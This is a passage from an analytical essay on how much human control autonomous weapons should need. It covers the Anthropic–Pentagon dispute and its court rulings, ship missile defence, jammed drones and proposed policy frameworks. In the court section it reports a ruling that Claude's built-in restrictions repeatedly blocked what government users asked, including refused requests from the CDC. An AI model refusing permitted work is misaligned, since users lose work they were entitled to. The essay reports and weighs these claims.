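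Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The company complained that the latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). The next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then issued the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Michael still kept negotiating and wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

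Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*, an Associated Press article, that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Rosen says that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but reportedly obtained a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The company would also provide its models only through the cloud and place security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. The contract is not public, but if the reports are right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, in a form that is easier to check. Lin found that Anthropic could not see directly how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

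### Who should set the limit

The government's main argument is that a supplier should not have authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If each supplier wrote its own limits, the rules of war might change whenever the Pentagon switched software. Amodei himself accepted that the department makes military decisions.

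Exceptions may also be impractical. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would probably not accept that in the middle of an operation.

These are good reasons to want public rules, and Rosen, who criticises the Pentagon's response, agrees that contracts cannot replace them. But "all lawful uses" sets a limit only if the law contains one. Rosen points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, which the department can rewrite. Leaving the matter to government therefore produces a fixed rule only if Congress passes one. Until then, the official who wants to use the weapon may also decide how much control it needs, which is the arrangement Schauer warns about. The argument from authority also doesn't show that a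 company must sell. A firm that declines a contract leaves the army free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

### The rulings

The courts have dealt mostly with how the government treated Anthropic. In March Lin temporarily blocked the measures. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She did not order the Pentagon to accept the two limits or to keep buying Claude.

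A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a separate case about a different supply-chain law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the decision to exclude Claude, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. He thought the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on regulation.

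The difference comes partly from the statutes. The one before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the one before Lin refers to "an adversary", which fits an American company less easily. The judges also read the facts differently. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to the overseas operation.

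Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. According to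 Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, the government was likely to appeal against her August ruling too.

One of the government's arguments is hard to reconcile with its demand. At a hearing in July, according to Huamani, its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant that the Pentagon must be able to trust its supplier. But if the Pentagon cannot rule out tampering with a model, it will also struggle to show that the model can safely operate a weapon unsupervised.

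### Fixed or conditional

Anthropic's reasons for refusing were less absolute than its language. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines", and the company told the court that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But in Anthropic's public statement, Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that today's systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also objected to the lack of proper oversight, which a government could supply.

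A limit like this is conditional, even if it allows no exceptions while the condition lasts. A bridge that is closed until engineers repair it is closed to everyone, including drivers who are sure it would hold. In the model's terms, Amodei's reason is that *p* is small and *l* is large at present. Better machines would weaken that reason and could eventually reverse it, but they wouldn't affect Heyns's objection, which doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. Someone who accepts Amodei's reason and someone who accepts Heyns's can therefore support the same prohibition today and disagree about it once the machines improve.

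If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the limit may also have allowed exceptions. The Pentagon would have had to follow a fixed rule, but Anthropic would have used its own judgment to consider requests one at a time. That might be defensible if, as Amodei argued, the company knows its model's weaknesses best. But a company that could lose a contract has reasons to misjudge, and Anthropic would have been deciding about operations it could not see.

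A conditional limit needs a test for when it ends and someone to apply that test. Amodei's statement sets no acceptable error rate and names no evaluator. Without these, a company under commercial pressure could decide too early that its model was reliable, and a company that dislikes weapons could judge its model unreliable indefinitely. A government that put the same limit into law could specify the tests, assign them to people who neither sell nor command the weapons, and require a public vote before the limit changed. The five states that left the mine treaty had to go through something like that vote.

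## Attacks too fast or too cut off for a human to approve

Under the strictest rule in this debate, no weapon may strike unless a person has approved that particular strike. It goes further than Roff and Moyes, who let one judgement cover several uses of force within an attack, and further than the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow autonomous attacks on some military objects. A ship's crew would need a separate approval for every missile it shot down, and a drone that lost contact with its pilot before the pilot had chosen a target could not attack.

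Armed forces can always follow a rule requiring human approval by not firing, though critics say they sometimes cannot. To defeat the rule, critics therefore have to show not only that nobody had time to approve, but also that holding fire would do great harm and that waiting for approval would protect hardly anyone. The two main cases that might meet this test are air defence, which Singapore has raised in Geneva, and drones whose radio link fails.

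### Seconds to save a ship

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. One radar searches the sky, a second tracks whatever the computer classifies as a threat, and a six-barrelled gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a 1988 version ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9.1 km and opens fire at 3.6 km. The gun fires by itself in automatic mode, while in manual mode the computer recommends firing and an operator fires the gun.

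The crew's main decision is therefore which mode to use, and they have to make it before a missile appears. In 1987 two missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to Military Machine, a website about weapons, the crew had not activated the ship's Phalanx, and the Navy later required automatic mode in combat zones. But automatic settings have their own dangers, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

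Suppose a ship first detects a missile 25 km away, approaching at 900 metres per second. The missile will hit in about 28 seconds. If eight arrive together and one operator must approve each shot in turn, the operator has about 3.5 seconds per missile.

These assumptions are too generous for a missile that skims the waves. In *Integrated Ship Defense* (2001), Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, who worked on the US Navy's self-defence systems, put the horizon for such missiles at about 18.5 km, partly because the Earth's curvature hides them beyond that distance. They allow 20 seconds from there to impact, at a speed slightly above the 900 metres per second used in the table, and say that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds. The operator must also approve the shot early enough for the gun to fire before impact.

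| Period available for approval | One missile | Each of eight |
|---|---|---|
| From 25 km until impact | 27.8 s | 3.5 s |
| From 18.5 km until impact | 20.6 s | 2.6 s |
| From 18.5 km until Phalanx fires at 3.6 km | 16.6 s | 2.1 s |
| From Phalanx's own ranking at 9.1 km until it fires | 6.1 s | 0.8 s |

In the third row, a 15-second decision about a single missile fits with less than two seconds to spare, so eight operators working in parallel could in theory each handle one. An officer could also approve fire at all eight missiles with one order, but the strict rule requires eight approvals.

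Many missiles are slower. GAO's *Comprehensive Strategy Needed to Improve Ship Cruise Missile Defense* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, listed eight types in service or expected soon, and five of them flew below the speed of sound. At 300 metres per second, a missile takes about 50 seconds to get from 18.5 km to 3.6 km. That is enough time for a person to approve a shot at one missile, so the strict rule can work for some air defence. It fails when missiles are very fast or arrive in large numbers.

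Waiting also uses up chances to shoot. Prengaman and colleagues explain that no single weapon is reliable enough, so a ship typically needs about three attempts at each missile. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the ship gets *m* attempts at each of *n* missiles, it stops them all with probability

(1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

This treats the attempts as independent. With *q* at 0.8 and eight missiles, the ship has a 94% chance of stopping them all if it gets three attempts at each, 72% with two, and 17% with one. If the crew loses only one of three attempts at each missile while waiting for approval, the chance that at least one missile gets through rises from 6% to 28%.

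A missile has nobody aboard, so human approval for shooting it down matters only if the object is actually something else, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. That is a serious risk near a coast, but an operator with two seconds and the same radar data as the computer is unlikely to notice the mistake.

### Drones that lose their pilots

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by video from its camera and sends commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the picture breaks up and the commands stop arriving. This often happens close to the target, where the enemy has put its jammers.

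The Kyiv Independent reports that terminal guidance lets a pilot click on a target while the video still works, and keeps the drone heading for it after the link starts to fail. The software follows the target's image much as a camera keeps a moving face in focus. A soldier quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* used such a drone against a tank and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it". According to the newsletter Trench Art, small short-range drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

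This kind of guidance satisfies even the strict rule, because the pilot saw that tank and approved an attack on it. But he can't change his mind after locking on. If he locks on from 2 km away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, the tank's crew has 72 seconds before it hits, in which they could climb out with their hands up. Armies have long accepted a similar risk with artillery shells.

The software can also lose the target that the pilot chose, so approving a strike gives the pilot less control over what the weapon hits. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

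There is less evidence of drones choosing targets for themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes the current state as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), also from Euromaidan Press, gives a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that navigate without GPS by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then identify military equipment in live video on the final approach. That could mean either finding the one launcher that planners chose or attacking any launcher that comes into view.

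In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that Ukraine's Hornet drone can "independently select its target", recognising a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without any connection to the pilot. France 24 examined 13 videos of drone strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 km from the front line. Such videos can't show whether a person or the software chose the target.

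The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. Operators had directed it towards the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey write in Asia Times that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage with unencrypted object-recognition code.

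Wreckage is better evidence than a video, although the investigators work for one side in the war. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, slightly overstates the drone's autonomy, since people had chosen the petrol station. The drone broke the strict rule only by choosing what to hit there. Requiring a person to approve a particular tank might not have saved anyone, because the drone missed and its operators had already been willing to attack a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a working video link might have seen a young woman running and, if he cared, turned away.

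An army can sometimes keep the human link despite jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both Russia and Ukraine had trouble with machine learning on drones in 2024 and early 2025, and used many more fibre-optic drones instead. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits how far the drone can fly, so it is a poor substitute for a Hornet 80 km behind the front. Within the cable's range, though, a commander can hardly argue that jamming made human approval impossible.

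Armies also have reasons for autonomy unrelated to jamming. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (Blanchard, 2026) mentions shortages of frontline personnel. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, hopes that full autonomy will multiply the country's force of small attack drones "by a factor of 100", according to The Kyiv Independent. In such cases a pilot could approve each strike, but the army doesn't have enough pilots or wants to use them elsewhere.

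### Approving a class of targets in advance

One option in these cases is for a person to approve a class of targets, an area and a period before the weapon starts. Warships have worked this way for decades. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) explains that operators need to manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine" instead of reacting to each threat as it appears.

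Prengaman and colleagues describe what such a doctrine contains. Officers assign a set of instructions to a sector around the ship. In one example, the gun fires automatically at any unidentified airborne object that the radar tracks at 500 knots or more. Officers can add limits on the object's altitude or on how close to the ship it will pass. They can also choose a more sensitive setting, which makes the weapon fire on weaker evidence.

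The designers decide how often the system may be wrong. A false automatic engagement by the gun must be ten times rarer than a false recommendation to the crew, and a false launch of a defensive missile must be a hundred times rarer. The underlying rate is secret. These limits are stricter than a rule requiring human approval, because such a rule sets no limit on how often the approver may be wrong.

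The officers have therefore decided what kind of object to attack, where, and on how much evidence, but not whether the object now approaching is a missile. That may hardly matter in empty ocean during a war. Under a busy air route, however, the same instructions could be reckless unless officers added other limits, because 500 knots (about 926 km/h) is close to an airliner's cruising speed. The quality of the advance decision depends on how well the officers know what else is in the sky.

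On land, people who approve a class of targets usually know less about what the weapon will find. Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what its targets look like. In normal use, the operator assigns each bomb a particular target. The manufacturer lets users set the policy on whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target, and has said it might add automatic selection of a second target. A change in policy or software could thus turn approval of one target into approval of a class.

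Sari then imagines such a weapon searching an area for two kinds of military vehicle. As with the Harpy, people would set the categories and the required certainty in advance, and they would also choose which kind to attack first. The weapon would classify a particular shape as an artillery piece rather than a lorry, so nobody would have weighed the danger to people near that target.

Sari describes three ways to handle that danger. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a link that jamming may have cut. It could weigh the danger itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that the legal rule involved is among the hardest to apply, and says current AI is not sophisticated enough to apply it. Or the weapon could abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

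The last option is the most promising for a weapon that has lost its link, but it works only if the weapon can detect the civilians. A drone might recognise a person beside a truck and miss the family asleep in the house behind it. The ICRC, as Sari quotes it, says that instructions given in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". That seems right for an attack in a town, but at sea, officers who watch the surrounding traffic and can switch the gun off are still taking precautions after setting it to automatic.

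Approval in advance can be a serious decision, then, but it doesn't satisfy the strict rule, because nobody approves the particular strike.

### Exempting defence against objects

Another reply is to keep the strict rule for attacks but exempt defence against incoming objects such as missiles. A person decides to protect a ship or base and accepts that a machine will shoot at whatever is about to hit it. This fits the argument from dignity, which doesn't apply to missiles.

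The exemption is harder to confine than this suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, newer versions of Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats, and those have people in them. NavWeaps describes a land version that went to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down mortar rounds. Its shells destroy themselves in the air, which reduces the risk to people below. But the wider system also locates the mortar and sends a drone with laser-guided weapons to kill its crew. A soldier could reasonably call both shooting down the rounds and killing the crew defence, so the exemption would have to cover only uncrewed munitions already on their way. Attacks on the mortar crew would stay under the ordinary rule.

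Drones make this harder because interceptors and attack drones can use much the same technology. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies are developing standalone software for many kinds of platform, including software for target recognition, navigation and the last-mile approach. An interceptor that recognises incoming drones might need little more than new training images to recognise trucks, so inspectors would again find it hard to tell an interceptor from an attack drone.

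The hard physical limits that Wood recommends are more reliable than labelling a weapon "defensive". A small drone bought as an interceptor can still fly to the next town and search for people, which a gun fixed to a ship's deck can't do. Investigators may learn afterwards what a drone's software was searching for, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but other manufacturers could make that harder by encrypting the code.

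An exemption is also less necessary for interceptor drones, because the drones they intercept are usually much slower than a supersonic missile. The operator of a Ukrainian Litavr interceptor confirms the target by sight from up to 2 km away and presses a button, and the interceptor then flies at the target by itself. A sensible exemption would therefore require approval whenever there is time for it. Approval might still not be required in some large drone raids, where many slow targets arrive at once, but an army could not remove the operator merely because the target is a machine.

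### Accepting the military cost

Defenders of the strict rule can also accept that it will sometimes make an army lose a target or even a battle. In those cases, a human decides to hold fire because nobody knows enough to approve the strike. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that an enemy's conduct doesn't release a state from its obligations under the laws of war, and that following those laws helps make military force legitimate. This is a good answer to a government that wants to ignore civilians because its enemy does. But existing law doesn't clearly require a person to approve every strike, so it doesn't follow from their argument that a state must accept such losses to keep this particular rule.

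Küsters and Conradie think that if Western states restrain themselves while their enemies don't, they will accept the drawbacks of restraint without the humanitarian or deterrent benefits that would justify them. They want restraint tied to commitments that each side can verify. They are too pessimistic about the humanitarian benefits, because Ukrainian restraint in using drones can save a farmer's life whether or not Russia shows similar restraint. But they are right that a country under invasion will find it hard to give up a useful weapon if its enemy doesn't.

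The harm from requiring human approval differs greatly between the two cases. Suppose a drone loses its link before the pilot has chosen a target, and the army orders it not to attack. A truck full of ammunition may reach the front, and soldiers may die as a result. Over a whole war, such losses could be very large. But the army can try again with a cable, another radio frequency or a missile aimed at a target that someone has already identified. Holding fire may also save a civilian driver whose truck looks military to the software. So the strict rule can do military harm when links are jammed, but it can still be defended. Anyone who wants to let a Hornet choose which trucks to attack has to argue that the military gain justifies the risk to people like that driver.

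The ship's crew can't try again. If they wait for eight separate approvals during a supersonic raid, many of them may die, and the missiles carry none of the people the strict rule is meant to protect. This case does defeat a rule with no exceptions, and it justifies letting fixed, short-range defences fire by themselves at uncrewed munitions that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to judge one at a time. Even then, officers must choose settings that keep other aircraft out of danger, and switch the gun back to manual when the threat has passed.

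## Policies that vary the degree of human control over weapons

A simple graded policy lets a ship's gun fire by itself at missiles but requires people to approve other attacks. A fuller policy needs a scale of human control, a list of features that move a weapon along the scale, and someone to apply the list. The policy is still a rule in Kaplow's sense if a government publishes in advance which level of control each situation requires, whereas an order to use whatever level is appropriate is a standard.

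### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey proposed a scale based on who selects a target and who starts the attack, with higher levels meaning less human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini use this scale in *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, with slightly different wording for levels 4 and 5.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
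| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | A pilot locks a missile on to a tank |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | An officer picks from five targets on a screen |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | A sentry robot waits for a soldier's approval |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode |
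| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission beforehand | A Harpy searches for radars |

At level 2 the officer must compare targets, while at level 3 pressing "approve" is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore think that level 3 protects poorly against automation bias, and they cite research suggesting that the bias gets worse when people can only override a machine. But level 2 can become level 3 if the software has already removed every sensible alternative. The scale also leaves out time and information, so an officer with twenty seconds per target and one with an hour can both be at level 3.

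Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any policy that applies one level of human control to every weapon. Level 5 might suit a planned attack when officers know where the targets are, but not a search for targets that turn up later. At level 4, faster weapons could leave the supervisor with nothing useful to do. Requiring level 1 or 2 for every weapon would outlaw missile defences that few people object to.

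### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini set out their fuller proposal in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. It begins with three roles that a person must always be able to perform.

The person must be a *fail-safe*, who stops the attack when the machine goes wrong. Machines make different mistakes from people. Image-recognition systems, for example, have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool them. A person who can see the bus would catch that mistake, even if the machine outperforms soldiers on average.

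The person must also be a *bearer of accountability*, whom a court could fairly convict. War crimes require intent or knowledge. If the software misreads a scene in a way nobody foresaw, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each say they had neither. Some suggest making the state pay for all damage, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation repairs harm but cannot replace a criminal conviction, which condemns the act on behalf of the international community.

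Finally, the person must act as a *moral agent*, so that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from a human intention. Including property makes this role very broad, because even a radar is an army's property. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some autonomous attacks on objects, so they presumably don't mean that each such attack needs a new human decision.

### A strict default with exceptions

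The level of control can vary as long as the person can still perform all three roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini group the relevant features under three headings:

- *What* the weapon is for: defence or attack, targets chosen beforehand or found on the way, and people or crewed vehicles as opposed to uncrewed objects.
- *Where* it operates: how quickly the surroundings change, whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and whether it may meet hostile autonomous machines.
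- *How* it works: whether it loiters, relies on learned decisions or acts as part of a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

If-then rules, which they call "bridge rules", connect these features to a level of human control. In one of their examples, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices, which is level 4.

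Where states have agreed no such rule, level 1 or 2 applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider only a few kinds of exception. They might accept level 4 for purely defensive weapons that attack objects. They might accept level 3 for a planned attack, where people have already chosen the target and the operator confirms that nothing important has changed. They might also accept level 3 for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places such as deserts or the high seas, if no civilians are present, because the operator can still see whether someone is wounded or surrendering. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, they favour a level closer to 1 or 2. They rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so limited that a person has in effect chosen the targets.

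Amoroso and Tamburrini's treatment of missiles shows how narrow that last exception is. If a pilot fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the pilot has still chosen the targets. But Brimstone, a British missile, can also search for targets inside an area set on a map. The pilot must believe there are targets in that area, since the missile can't loiter, but the missile selects which ones to hit. They call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it.

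This proposal differs from the ICRC's mainly in its default. The ICRC would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that are unpredictable by design, and permit the rest under conditions that include human supervision. A Harpy that its operators could watch and call off might meet those conditions. Under the stricter default, nobody could use it to select radars until states had agreed on an exception.

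### A gun, a trench and a town

Suppose an army wants to use a loitering munition that recognises soldiers by camera, first over a trench line in open country that civilians have left, and later over a town. The table applies the model to both uses and to a ship's missile defence.

| Feature | Ship-defence gun | Munition over the trench | Munition over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Defends against uncrewed missiles | Attacks soldiers it finds in flight | The same |
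| Where | Open sea, with little other traffic | No civilians, but some soldiers may be wounded or surrendering | Civilians move about constantly |
| How | Fixed to the ship, with simple rules | Loiters and relies on learned image recognition | The same |
| Default | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 or 2 |
| Least control an exception could allow | Level 4 | Level 3 | No exception |

The gun is the clearest case for an exception. An operator can't veto each of eight shots fired in a few seconds, but can switch the gun off if it starts tracking an airliner. Officers have to put many of the safeguards in place earlier, when they choose the sector and settings. If they set the gun to fire at small boats, it is attacking people, and the exception no longer covers it.

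Over the trench, the absence of civilians favours level 3, while loitering and learned recognition favour level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no formula for weighing these features, so whoever drafts the exception must decide. Level 3 seems defensible if the operator has a clear picture and enough time to notice a soldier with his hands up. It also needs less bandwidth than levels 1 and 2. If the link fails completely before anyone approves a target, the munition must not attack.

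In the town, a person must choose each target, and the law may still forbid the strike because of the people nearby. An army that can't keep a reliable link there would have to use another weapon or wait.

The model has a practical weakness because states would have to agree on each exception, so one government could block the exception for ship defence. Until states agreed, the default would endanger crews by making them wait for approval, and navies would ignore it. A treaty would therefore need to contain this exception from the start. Amoroso and Tamburrini do expect negotiated exceptions for systems like Phalanx to reduce opposition to a treaty.

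### Directive 3000.09

The US armed forces have had a graded policy since 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

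The directive most clearly varies the number of officials who must approve a weapon before anyone can use it. An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the forces can field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

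The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the area and time its commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. They also examine its legal review and tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere. A weapon needs new reviews if its software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

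Four groups of weapons are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel, meaning military equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at materiel;
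- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or to autonomous cyber capabilities. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A commander who sends a weapon to look for armoured vehicles in a map square is therefore using an autonomous weapon. A homing missile, however, counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its sensor switches on, so whether it skips the reviews can depend on how crews are supposed to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely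 confuse the categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights.

Under the directive, the ship's gun would be exempt and the munition over the trench would need both reviews. Using the munition in the town would require new reviews if the officials had approved it only for open country. But the directive doesn't specify how much control is needed in a town, so the reviewers could approve level 5 there if they thought judgement before launch was enough. An official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

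On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, and there seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text may still apply.

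The memorandum calls for an update that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It also calls for rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct, but at the same time for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It doesn't repeat the directive's phrase about human judgment. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put soldiers and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise their judgment.

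### Why the United States refuses a fixed threshold

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on the American position, identifies three arguments that US delegates repeatedly make in Geneva. The delegates say that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution, that fixed standards could weaken armed forces whose enemies accept no such limits, and that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons remain accountable in any case. They add that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

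The point about a single threshold is a good argument against requiring the same level of human control everywhere, but not against bridge rules. The Lieber Institute essay illustrates the American view by saying that a counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. A treaty could include that distinction and fix a level for each case, so the United States needs another reason to leave the levels open. The strongest is probably that nobody can foresee every weapon and situation, and treaties are slow to change. That supports making exceptions easy to revise, but the stricter default could still apply until they are revised.

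The argument from accountability is weaker because a court can convict an officer who had little chance of preventing the mistake. "Good faith" has a similar problem, since an officer who sincerely trusts a bad targeting tool is acting in good faith. Requiring "care" is stricter, but without a list of required checks, investigators would have to decide after the attack what a careful officer should have checked.

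### Scores and minimums

Numbers might seem to offer a more definite standard than "appropriate". Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score how well a state controls a cyber weapon that selects its own targets. They rate five features from 0 to 1: how well the state *understands* the weapon, can *predict* its targets, can *override* it, has *time* to intervene and can *audit* what it did. The total is

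0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The pass mark rises with the probability π that the target is civilian. It also depends on *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. They say the weights and the value of *R* are illustrative, and that no court has adopted such a ratio.

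A weapon could get full marks for everything except time, where it scores 0 because each action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can see it. Its total would be 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10, or 0.90, which passes the 0.875 threshold even though nobody could use the override in time.

A footnote in the paper gives an example of this kind of problem, a weapon that scores only 0.60 on override but passes with a total of 0.88. It says each feature should therefore also be checked against its own minimum, which is 1 − 1/*R* (about 0.93) for override and π for the others. The table shows how low each score can fall under either test when the pass mark is 0.875.

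| Feature | Weight | Lowest passing score if only the total counts and the rest are perfect | Separate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 |

Setting a minimum for each feature fits human control better than a weighted sum, because a person needs all three of these: knowledge of what is happening, time to act and some means of stopping the weapon. In a weighted sum, a strong feature can make up for a missing one, so a perfect log of what happened can offset having no time to stop it.

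The minimums also make the weights irrelevant to whether a weapon passes, because any weapon that meets all five minimums reaches the required total. The total could still help to compare weapons or track improvements.

Yet the treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose mentions only the total score. It would hold a state responsible for harm its weapon causes unless the state shows that the total exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A weapon could exceed the pass mark even if nobody had time to stop it. The drafters could fix this by requiring every feature to reach its minimum.

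Minimum scores also have drawbacks. A weapon that scores 0.84 on one feature fails while another that scores 0.85 passes, although the difference may come from the person doing the scoring. Nayak and colleagues constructed a hypothetical well-governed defensive system and gave it a total of 0.91. Three runs of a language model that had not seen their scores gave it between 0.80 and 0.82. In both the researchers' scoring and the model's, all eleven real cyber operations in the study fell far short, so the method seems better at identifying very poor control than at certifying good control.

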